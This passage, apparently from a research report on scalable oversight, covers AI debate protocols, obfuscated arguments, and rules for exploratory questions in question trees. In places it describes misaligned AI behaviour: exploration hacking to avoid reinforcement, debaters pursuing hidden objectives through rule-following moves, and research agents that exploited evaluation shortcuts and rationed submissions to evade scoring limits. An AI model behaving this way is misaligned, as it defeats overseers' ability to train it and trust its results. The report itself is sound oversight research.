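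Harth illustrates the point with a textbook exercise. Let T be an operator on R⁷, which is a linear rule that turns any list of seven real numbers into another, and let I be the operator that changes nothing. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every list into zeros. The task is to prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent. Harth splits a proof into seven claims, given here with small changes:

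1. There is a real number λ and a nonzero vector v such that Tv = λv. (λ is an eigenvalue of T, and v is an eigenvector.)
2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. The number α = (λ + ½)² + ¾ is positive.
5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that (T² + T + I)v = αv, which is not zero.
6. Claim 5 implies that (T² + T + I)ᵏv = αᵏv, which is not zero for any k.
7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

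If Bob disputes claim 3, the judge multiplies out the right-hand side and gets λ² + λ + ¼ + ¾. She needs school algebra for this, but she doesn't need to know what an eigenvector is. If he disputes claim 1, she can look up the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue. Only claims 2 and 7 need someone to explain a concept from linear algebra.

Finding the proof is harder, because the exercise doesn't mention eigenvalues. The 7 is also misleading, since all that matters is that it is odd. The statement is false in the plane, because T² + T + I is zero if T rotates every vector by a third of a turn. A student who played with rotations might notice this, wonder what changes in odd dimensions, and arrive at eigenvalues. The finished proof doesn't mention the rotations, and the judge can check it without knowing about them.

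Harth also gives a shorter version with three main claims: the eigenvector exists, some positive α satisfies (T² + T + I)v = αv, and the result follows. The formula for α comes up only if Bob doubts that such a number exists. A judge checking the final step can treat α as a positive number and ignore where it came from.

### What an overseer can still check

Each of the seven claims has a clear use, so the argument satisfies the relevance rule even if the model found it by playing with rotations or after thousands of failed attempts. Debate applies the rule to the argument presented and doesn't restrict the search that produced it. Similarly, a debater defending Fermat's Last Theorem could present modularity as a component of the argument, as Wiles could after 1986, regardless of why anyone first studied it.

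This preserves part of what accountability requires. An overseer can read what each claim is for, ask for the support beneath it, and check the step where the debate ends. But she can't conclude that the argument produced the model's belief. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in *Debate update* (2020) that even an honest debater may have to give an argument unlike its own reasoning, because it has to justify intuitions and shortcuts to a judge who doesn't share them. She also can't attribute a share of the search to any one question, since the same training serves every question the model will answer.

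The overseer also doesn't learn what the model found but left out. Suppose a model knows two safe designs for a bridge and defends the one that benefits a particular supplier. Every claim it makes may be true. The other debater could reveal the second design, but only if that debater knows about the design and expects the judge to prefer it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a related problem, in which models pursue hidden objectives through honest moves that follow the rules, for instance by disclosing information they shouldn't.

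### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, when they tested debate with people on physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test. They saw no such way to expose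 the physics arguments.

A false argument is hard to refute in debate when neither debater knows where the flaw is. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 basic steps, arranged in a tree that splits in two at each of ten levels. Her conclusion needs every step, and one step is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Bob has to guess a branch at each level, so he reaches the bad step with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. He would need about 710 debates for an even chance of reaching it at least once, and by then the judge could have read most of the argument.

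The judge also can't reject long arguments just because Bob says they contain an error. An honest argument with 1,024 correct steps looks the same to her as a flawed one, because the step she checks is right and the opponent insists that the mistake must be somewhere else.

The problem is linked to the freedom that makes debate attractive, which is that a model can search for an answer without using human-sized steps. An expert may answer a question quickly with concepts that took her years to learn, but an argument that a layperson can follow is long and leaves those concepts out, so her expertise may not help her find an error in it. A model that searches without human-sized steps could be in the same position, confident of the answer but unable to say which of a thousand small claims is false.

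### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In each round, she earns a reward if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one. In the last round, human judgment replaces his estimates.

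Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while rejecting the conclusion outright. Alice has to show his numbers are wrong, but the subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error there is at most 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't locate.

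An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim the debate might reach and her argument is stable. Stability means that, for some fairly small number ρ, an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of n claims, ρ = n, so ρ = 7 for Harth's proof. Harth's shorter version has ρ = 3 at the top, but only because it moves the other claims down a level.

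When both assumptions hold and the debate has d rounds, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. For any strategy she might adopt, there is also a Bob against whom her average payoff is at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, complete honesty earns at least 1/256, while a prover who is right 60% of the time can earn at most 0.6/256 plus η. Training that reaches the intended equilibrium therefore makes Alice answer nearly all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the theorem in July 2026 after finding a mistake in how an earlier version defined stability.

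The limit on Alice's payoff holds even when her argument is unstable, so she can lose with a correct argument if it is too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend precisely on each claim, and suggest that debaters could prove those parts in Lean. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

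For stepping stones, the theorem's most important limit is that it gives no way to find Bob. The proof constructs him with a learning procedure that nobody can run, because each step uses the correct answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not too much larger than Alice, provided that each claim has only a few subclaims. With q subclaims per claim, the bound on his size is proportional to q × 2^(3q), so the bound for ten subclaims is about 84 million times the bound for two. The theorem also assumes that Alice already has a good decomposition.

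### Later protocols and experiments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Bob's task further. Alice commits to an answer for every subclaim. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how errors could change the conclusion. Over d rounds, he catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

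The gain depends heavily on the type of argument. In the example with 1,024 steps, ρ = 2 and d = 10, so the guarantee is 1 in 1,024, no better than Bob's blind guesses. Suppose instead that an argument has five levels and each claim rests on a majority of 99 papers, two thirds of them in favour. It has more than nine billion basic claims, yet Bob still catches a false conclusion at least once in 1,024 debates on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only use of human judgment is to ask people questions and read their answers. Long chains in which every link matters therefore remain a problem, and many results that rest on stepping stones are such chains.

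Attempts to train debaters this way have made little progress. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, because their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

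Experiments with other forms of debate have had better results. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that once the judge was capable enough, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, on code, logic and mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved human judgments but had mixed effects on weaker language models, sometimes lowering their accuracy. Both papers measure how well judges decide, not whether debaters discover arguments that a question tree would miss.

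### Exploration during training

In debate, the stepping-stone objection applies to training rather than to the judge's work, because the debaters can present only what they have found, which depends on what training leads them to try.

Training has one advantage over a question tree for exploration, which is that a debater can keep what it has learned. In weak HCH, a worker's knowledge disappears when she returns her answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) assumes that debaters draw on knowledge from self-play as well as from their earlier training. A model might learn about modular forms from debates on elliptic curves and later use them on Fermat's equation. Each training question would have its own purpose, as Taniyama's did, and nobody would have to foresee the connection. A broad enough range of training questions could therefore provide much of the benefit of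 exploratory questions.

But the reward for winning debates could be a deceptive objective. An idea gets no reward until it helps a debater win, so training may abandon a line of thought that needs several more ideas before it becomes useful. Self-play adds no pressure to find a missing idea if the opponent doesn't know it either. If neither Alice nor Bob has heard of Hawaii, Alaska can win every debate about where to go on holiday. Free search also brings back the risk of malign search, since a model may discover how to fool the judge before it discovers a better argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, rather than only on which answers a judge could verify.

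Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. One requirement is an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. They don't yet know how to obtain one. Their main concern is exploration hacking, where a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One test they propose is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to overlook good counterarguments. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would gain.

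These tests might expose a debater that withholds an argument within its reach, but they would be much less informative about a distant stepping stone. If somebody had trained debaters on Fermat's equation alone in 1960, further training could have brought no improvement for a long time, and a model that predicted the gains from exploration would have had little basis for predicting any from elliptic curves.

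## Rules for permitting exploratory questions in a tree

An overseer can't tell how much of a debater's training went into any one question. A question tree could instead show her each exploratory question and how much work it took. The tree would need a rule to limit exploration, since workers can always think of more questions.

Two of the four candidate rules are based on published sources. A reader's comment on the blog post *Breaking Questions Down* (2020) recommends questions that help with several goals. The chat that Saunders summarised in *Amplification Discussion Notes* separates proposing solutions from evaluating them, which suggests letting workers pursue anything but checking each result strictly before anyone uses it. The other two rules were devised for this report and borrow from existing systems. One reserves part of the budget for questions labelled exploratory, using the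 kind of ledger that Ought described. The other keeps a searchable record of results and their origins, like the fact graph in Danus. None of these sources gives a complete rule for question trees, so most of the details in the table were also devised for this report.

| | Several root questions | Exploration budget | Shared record | Check on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A worker who can name two root questions that the answer would help | Workers drawing on a reserved fund | Any worker with a relevant question, who then files everything she finds | Anyone, without giving a reason |
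| Who pays | The named root questions, in shares | The root question, as overhead | The question that produced the result | A common pool |
| Who checks | Whoever admits the question | Workers who might use the result | Whoever takes a result from the record | A separate checker |
| What reaches the root | Answers with stated uses | Results that somebody recognises as useful | Results that a search turns up, with their origins | Results that pass, each with a stated use |
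| How it fails | Nobody can name the uses yet | Nobody recognises the useful result | Nobody searches for the right thing | The checker passes useless or harmful results |

### Questions that serve several root questions

*Breaking Questions Down* requires that you could answer the original question if an oracle answered all of its subquestions. This strict standard describes a complete set of components and leaves no obvious place for clues. The post's author admits not yet knowing how to tell good questions from bad ones.

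The commenter advises starting from several related root questions and looking for intermediate questions that help answer more than one. The result is no longer a tree, because a question can have several parents. For example, someone worried about covid could ask how likely a person is to catch it from some activity, or how likely it is that a person who has covid caught it from that activity. Either answer might settle the original question, but the first is easier to reuse in other decisions.

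In the comment, this is a way to find good questions. A rule that every question must help answer two root questions would be stricter and would exclude Frey's curve, whose only visible use in 1984 was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The idea works better as a second way for a question to qualify. A worker may ask a question that doesn't help answer the one above it if it would help answer at least two root questions. Workers would then have to know the root questions, and in Ought's basic tree they don't know them.

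People seem to choose subgoals in a similar way when they find their way around. Correa, Ho and colleagues, in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), modelled a traveller who picks one set of subgoals, Z, for all the journeys she might have to make in a network of places. The value of the set is

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) · V(s, g; Z), summed over all starts s and goals g.

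Here p(s, g) is the probability of having to travel from s to g, and V(s, g; Z) is the best score she can get on that journey using the subgoals in Z. Each step and each unit of planning time lowers the score. Every journey that a subgoal makes easier therefore adds to its value.

Correa and colleagues then tested 806 people on 30 networks of eight places. Each person learned one network by making 30 journeys across it, with shorter trips in between, and then said which place they would visit on the way from one point to another. The best predictor of these choices was betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. In a row of five places, A to E, C lies between four of the six pairs of other places, and B lies between three. Among theories that derive subgoals from a purpose they serve, a version of the planning-cost model fitted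 best. People who chose subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter routes.

This supports the commenter's advice only indirectly. The model assumes a common set of subgoals, so the experiment did not test whether sharing them is better. The instructions also told participants that setting subgoals might help, and the main evidence is what they said they would do. Subgoals can also add work. In the model, stopping at a midpoint shortened two systematic searches but lengthened a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. Trying every set of subgoals to find the best one also takes more computation than solving a single task, so it can save computation only over many tasks.

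A bigger difference is that Correa and colleagues' participants could study a map showing every connection. Betweenness counts the routes on the map, and in 1960 no known route led from modularity to Fermat's equation. Modularity would have received no credit in a tree whose only roots were Fermat's Last Theorem and some close relatives. But if the tree's overseer had included several open questions about elliptic curves, a worker could have justified studying modularity to help answer them, and her results would have been available when Frey found the link. Mathematicians reached the proof in much the same way. The rule can therefore admit a stepping stone to one root because it is useful for others, but in this case that would have depended on the overseer including the elliptic curve questions for reasons unrelated to Fermat.

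Of the four rules, this one changes accountability least. An overseer can still read what every question is for, and the subanswers still have to support the conclusion. The ledger has to divide the time spent on a question among the roots it serves, so a 12-hour question that serves three roots might add four hours to each. If one root drops out, the other two are each assigned six. The declaration is the weak point, because a worker who wants to pursue something can usually think of a second root question that it might help. CoCo-Prover has the same weakness, since nothing in it automatically checks whether a lemma would help the goals listed for it.

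### A fixed budget for exploration

A worker who can't name any use for a question needs a different kind of permission. Suppose that a tree has 1,000 worker-hours and its overseer reserves 100 of them for exploratory questions, each with one hour of work. If every one of these probes has an independent 1% chance of producing something useful, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

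On average, the fund saves more time than it uses if a success saves more than about 158 hours of other work, since 63% of 158 is about 100. This assumes that further successes save nothing more.

The overseer can judge the fund by its record, since she can't judge a probe by its purpose. Over 20 such trees, a 1% success rate should produce about 20 useful results. If the trees produce only two, she can reduce the fund. Every probe has a label, a readable answer and a known cost, which is recorded in the ledger as overhead on the root question. This satisfies the cost condition for the fund as a whole, though not for each question in it. Workers could abuse the label by applying it to ordinary work they don't want to justify, or to safe questions that make the fund look productive.

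The 63% figure also holds only if the probes are independent, which is doubtful when the workers are copies of one person or model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of identical agents making identical choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, the agents each had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. If 100 probes cover only 20 different questions, the chance of a success falls to about 18%.

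Giving each explorer a different place to start can reduce this duplication. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

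Wen and colleagues assigned a direction to each member of one team but not to the members of another. The team without assignments soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own outputs. The team with assigned directions kept more approaches going, improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, the directions, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, were intentionally ambiguous. In preliminary tests, more detailed instructions about how to work often made the agents less flexible and less successful.

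An exploration fund could use the same method, with one explorer assigned to elliptic curves, another to knots and so on. But all nine of these agents were trying to raise a known score, so each of their ideas had a stated use. The comparison suggests how to spread out a search, but it doesn't show that questions without a purpose are worth funding.

In the 1960 tree, the explorer assigned to elliptic curves might have used her hour to count the solutions of one curve modulo several primes and notice that the numbers matched a modular form. She could not have proved modularity, and a worker studying exponents would have seen no use for the match. The 1% in the calculation therefore has to be the chance that a probe produces a useful result and that somebody recognises it while the tree is still running. If 1% of probes produce a useful result but workers recognise only one in ten of those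 results, the chance of a recognised success in 100 probes is about 9.5%.

### The cost of recognising a useful answer

Looking for those uses can take longer than the probes. If 50 workers each spend six minutes judging each of the 100 results, recognition takes 500 hours. With the probes, exploration then takes 600 of the tree's 1,000 hours. For exploration to save more time than it uses on average, a success would have to save more than about 946 hours, but only 400 remain. Exploring this much makes sense only if the result decides whether the tree can answer the root question at all, or if other trees can use it too.

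An overseer who wanted to keep the total at 100 hours could run only 16 probes, because each one takes an hour to answer and five hours to judge. The chance of at least one success would be about 15%. Circulating every result could also do harm beyond the lost time, since irrelevant text made models' reasoning less accurate in experiments by Yang, Lee and their colleagues.

An index takes less time than having everyone read every result. Suppose one worker spends 0.1 hours on each result and forwards it to the two people most likely to need it, who each spend another 0.1 hours. Recognition then takes 30 hours instead of 500, which brings the total to 130 hours. If the indexer forwards half of the useful results to the right person, the chance of a recognised success is about 39%. The same 600 hours as before would allow 461 probes and raise the chance to about 90%, so on these figures the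 index is much better even though it misses half of the useful results.

But this calculation assumes that the indexer misses results at random. She has to guess which question a result might help, so she is filtering answers for relevance instead of questions. She will forward a result about bus timetables to whoever is working on buses, but she won't forward one about modular forms to somebody working on Fermat's equation, and running more probes won't change that. The index makes exploration practical mainly for results whose use is clear once the answer is known. These include surprises that filtering the questions would have excluded, but not stepping stones that still need another discovery to connect them to the goal.

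### A shared record that any worker can search

A shared record could keep results of that kind until someone can use them. It would store each result with the question that led to it, the worker who found it, the earlier results it depends on and the resources spent finding it. Workers would file what they noticed even if the person above them had no use for it, and anyone in the tree could search the record later. This rule mainly gives workers more freedom in what they report, rather than in which questions they ask.

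This addresses the loss of results that have to pass up through people who don't need them. The worker who found that the bridge's steel was too thin could file the measurement while returning only the price of paint. The top worker would find it when she searched for anything about the steel. Somebody forecasting rush-hour demand could also find the result about school hours, if she searched for changes in punctuality as well as passenger numbers.

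Searching takes little time because people don't have to read every entry. If 50 workers each make five searches of six minutes, the total is 25 hours. But every search starts from an idea of what would be useful. In 1960, the record could have held Taniyama's question under elliptic curves and modular forms, but a worker on exponent 4,003 had no reason to look there. By 1984, Frey had an elliptic curve and would have known where to search. The record might also have held Wiles's early attempt with Iwasawa theory until it became useful. That took three years for Wiles's attempt and almost three decades for Taniyama's question, so the record would have to outlast any single tree.

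A group can have information and still fail to use it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so most of these failures came from how the agents shared and weighed the facts, not from an inability to reason about them. A record would help if one worker could read everything relevant in it, but that becomes impossible as the record grows.

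Communication doesn't necessarily prevent wasted effort. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

The record of origins makes it easy to trace a result and count the time it took against a question. When somebody reuses a result that took 10 hours, the ledger can move some of those hours from the original question to hers. If a result turns out to be wrong, the tree can withdraw everything that depends on it, as Danus does. Wen and colleagues also kept their agents' shared findings and other important logs outside the agents' workspaces, so no agent could delete them by accident.

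Completeness is harder to preserve. Stuhlmüller's case for separate steps relied on workers seeing very little, but a worker who can search the whole record can see a great deal, and a misleading entry could influence workers in every branch. The tree would need a log of every entry a worker opened, including those she did not cite. Even then, an overseer could not see how those entries affected her answer.

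### Free generation with a check on use

The most permissive rule lets anyone pursue any question and requires relevance only when a worker wants to use a result. The worker must then explain what the result contributes to her own question, and a separate checker decides whether the result is sound and contributes what she claims. Seed-Prover comes close to this rule because it proves thousands of conjectures before discarding most of them as unrelated or too easy.

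Anthropic tried something similar in software security. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and let them decide where to look. The agents discussed their work on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. In the comparison, agents worked alone in parts of the code that the researchers had chosen.

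With Mythos Preview, the free group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. The assigned agents had to search the core code, but about half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number per token, so much of the group's advantage came from being able to search elsewhere. Free search was still not a substitute for targeted search. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the assigned agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens.

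These agents all knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, and each one they found counted on its own. A stepping stone is harder to check because it has no value until somebody connects it to something else.

The quality of the check matters more as the search widens. Suppose that the checker accepts every useful result and wrongly accepts 5% of the useless ones. Of 100 results, one is useful and 99 are not, so the checker passes the useful one along with about five others. In general, if a share u of the results is useful and the checker wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, the number of useless results it passes for each useful one is

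f(1 − u)/u.

| Share of results that are useful | 5% wrongly accepted | 1% wrongly accepted | 0.1% wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 1 |

A relevance filter that raises the useful share of results from 1% to 10% therefore makes a mediocre checker acceptable. Without the filter, a checker needs an error rate of about 0.1% to do as well as one with a 1% error rate does with it.

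Adding a second checker that makes independent mistakes would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.25%. A copy of the first checker may accept the same bad results. A checker that shares only half of the first one's mistakes would still let through at least 2.5% of useless results, or about two and a half for each useful one.

Wider search also gives harmful proposals more chances to get past the checker. If each bad proposal has a 0.1% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten bad proposals and about 63% with 1,000. The risk rises faster if the search learns from the checker's verdicts. Christiano accepted in *Amplification Discussion Notes* that a practical system would need a way to keep the evaluating model ahead of the generating model, but the chat set that problem aside.

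Wen and colleagues saw this happen even though they had tried to make their tests hard to exploit. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let it score well without solving the intended problem of learning from a weak teacher. Limiting how often agents could submit results for scoring suppressed such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same tricks. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

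In mathematics, Lean can make it very unlikely that a false lemma is accepted, but it doesn't check whether a true lemma is useful. In the 1960 tree, someone could have studied modularity freely, but the work would have stayed in the pool until Ribet showed in 1986 what it contributed to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Under this rule, an overseer can check any argument that reaches the root and see what each part is for. She doesn't learn what led the workers to it, and she can divide the pool's hours among questions only by an arbitrary formula. If workers spend 500 hours in the pool and the root uses one result that took an hour, the other 499 hours may have been needed to find that result or may have been wasted.

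### Exploration in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest published example combines features of several of these rules. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work.

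OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. Some tried to prove that fluids governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. OpenAI also set some "easier" problems alongside the prize problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by showing that such a fluid can break down with no outside force.

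This result led OpenAI to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. The company encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

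The set of easier problems worked like an exploration budget. The Euler problem took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000. Even if the agents averaged only a tenth of that time on Navier–Stokes, the Euler work would have used less than 6% as many agent-hours. But the two problems were obviously related from the start, so a worker following the relevance rule could have asked about Euler as a clue. The surprise was that the agents solved it. OpenAI also did not run the search without the Euler solution, so nobody knows how much it helped.

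Codex selected which findings other groups would see, so an insight it rated unimportant might never have left the group that found it. Lean then strictly checked the finished proof, so errors in the messages between agents could waste effort but could not make the proof wrong.

OpenAI paid for all of this without having to assign the cost of each line of inquiry to a particular question. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Work on all the problems used about 300 billion output tokens, including 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. But OpenAI used a stronger internal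 model whose running costs are not public.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. An overseer who read one every ten seconds would need 7,500 hours, so she would have to rely on summaries or a record of which results depended on which. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a record.

The dispute over credit shows why where an idea came from can matter even when its proof is correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that OpenAI's proofs differ significantly from theirs. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models,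 but considers this unlikely. A log of the agents' messages could show which group first had an idea, but not whether the model had learned it in training.
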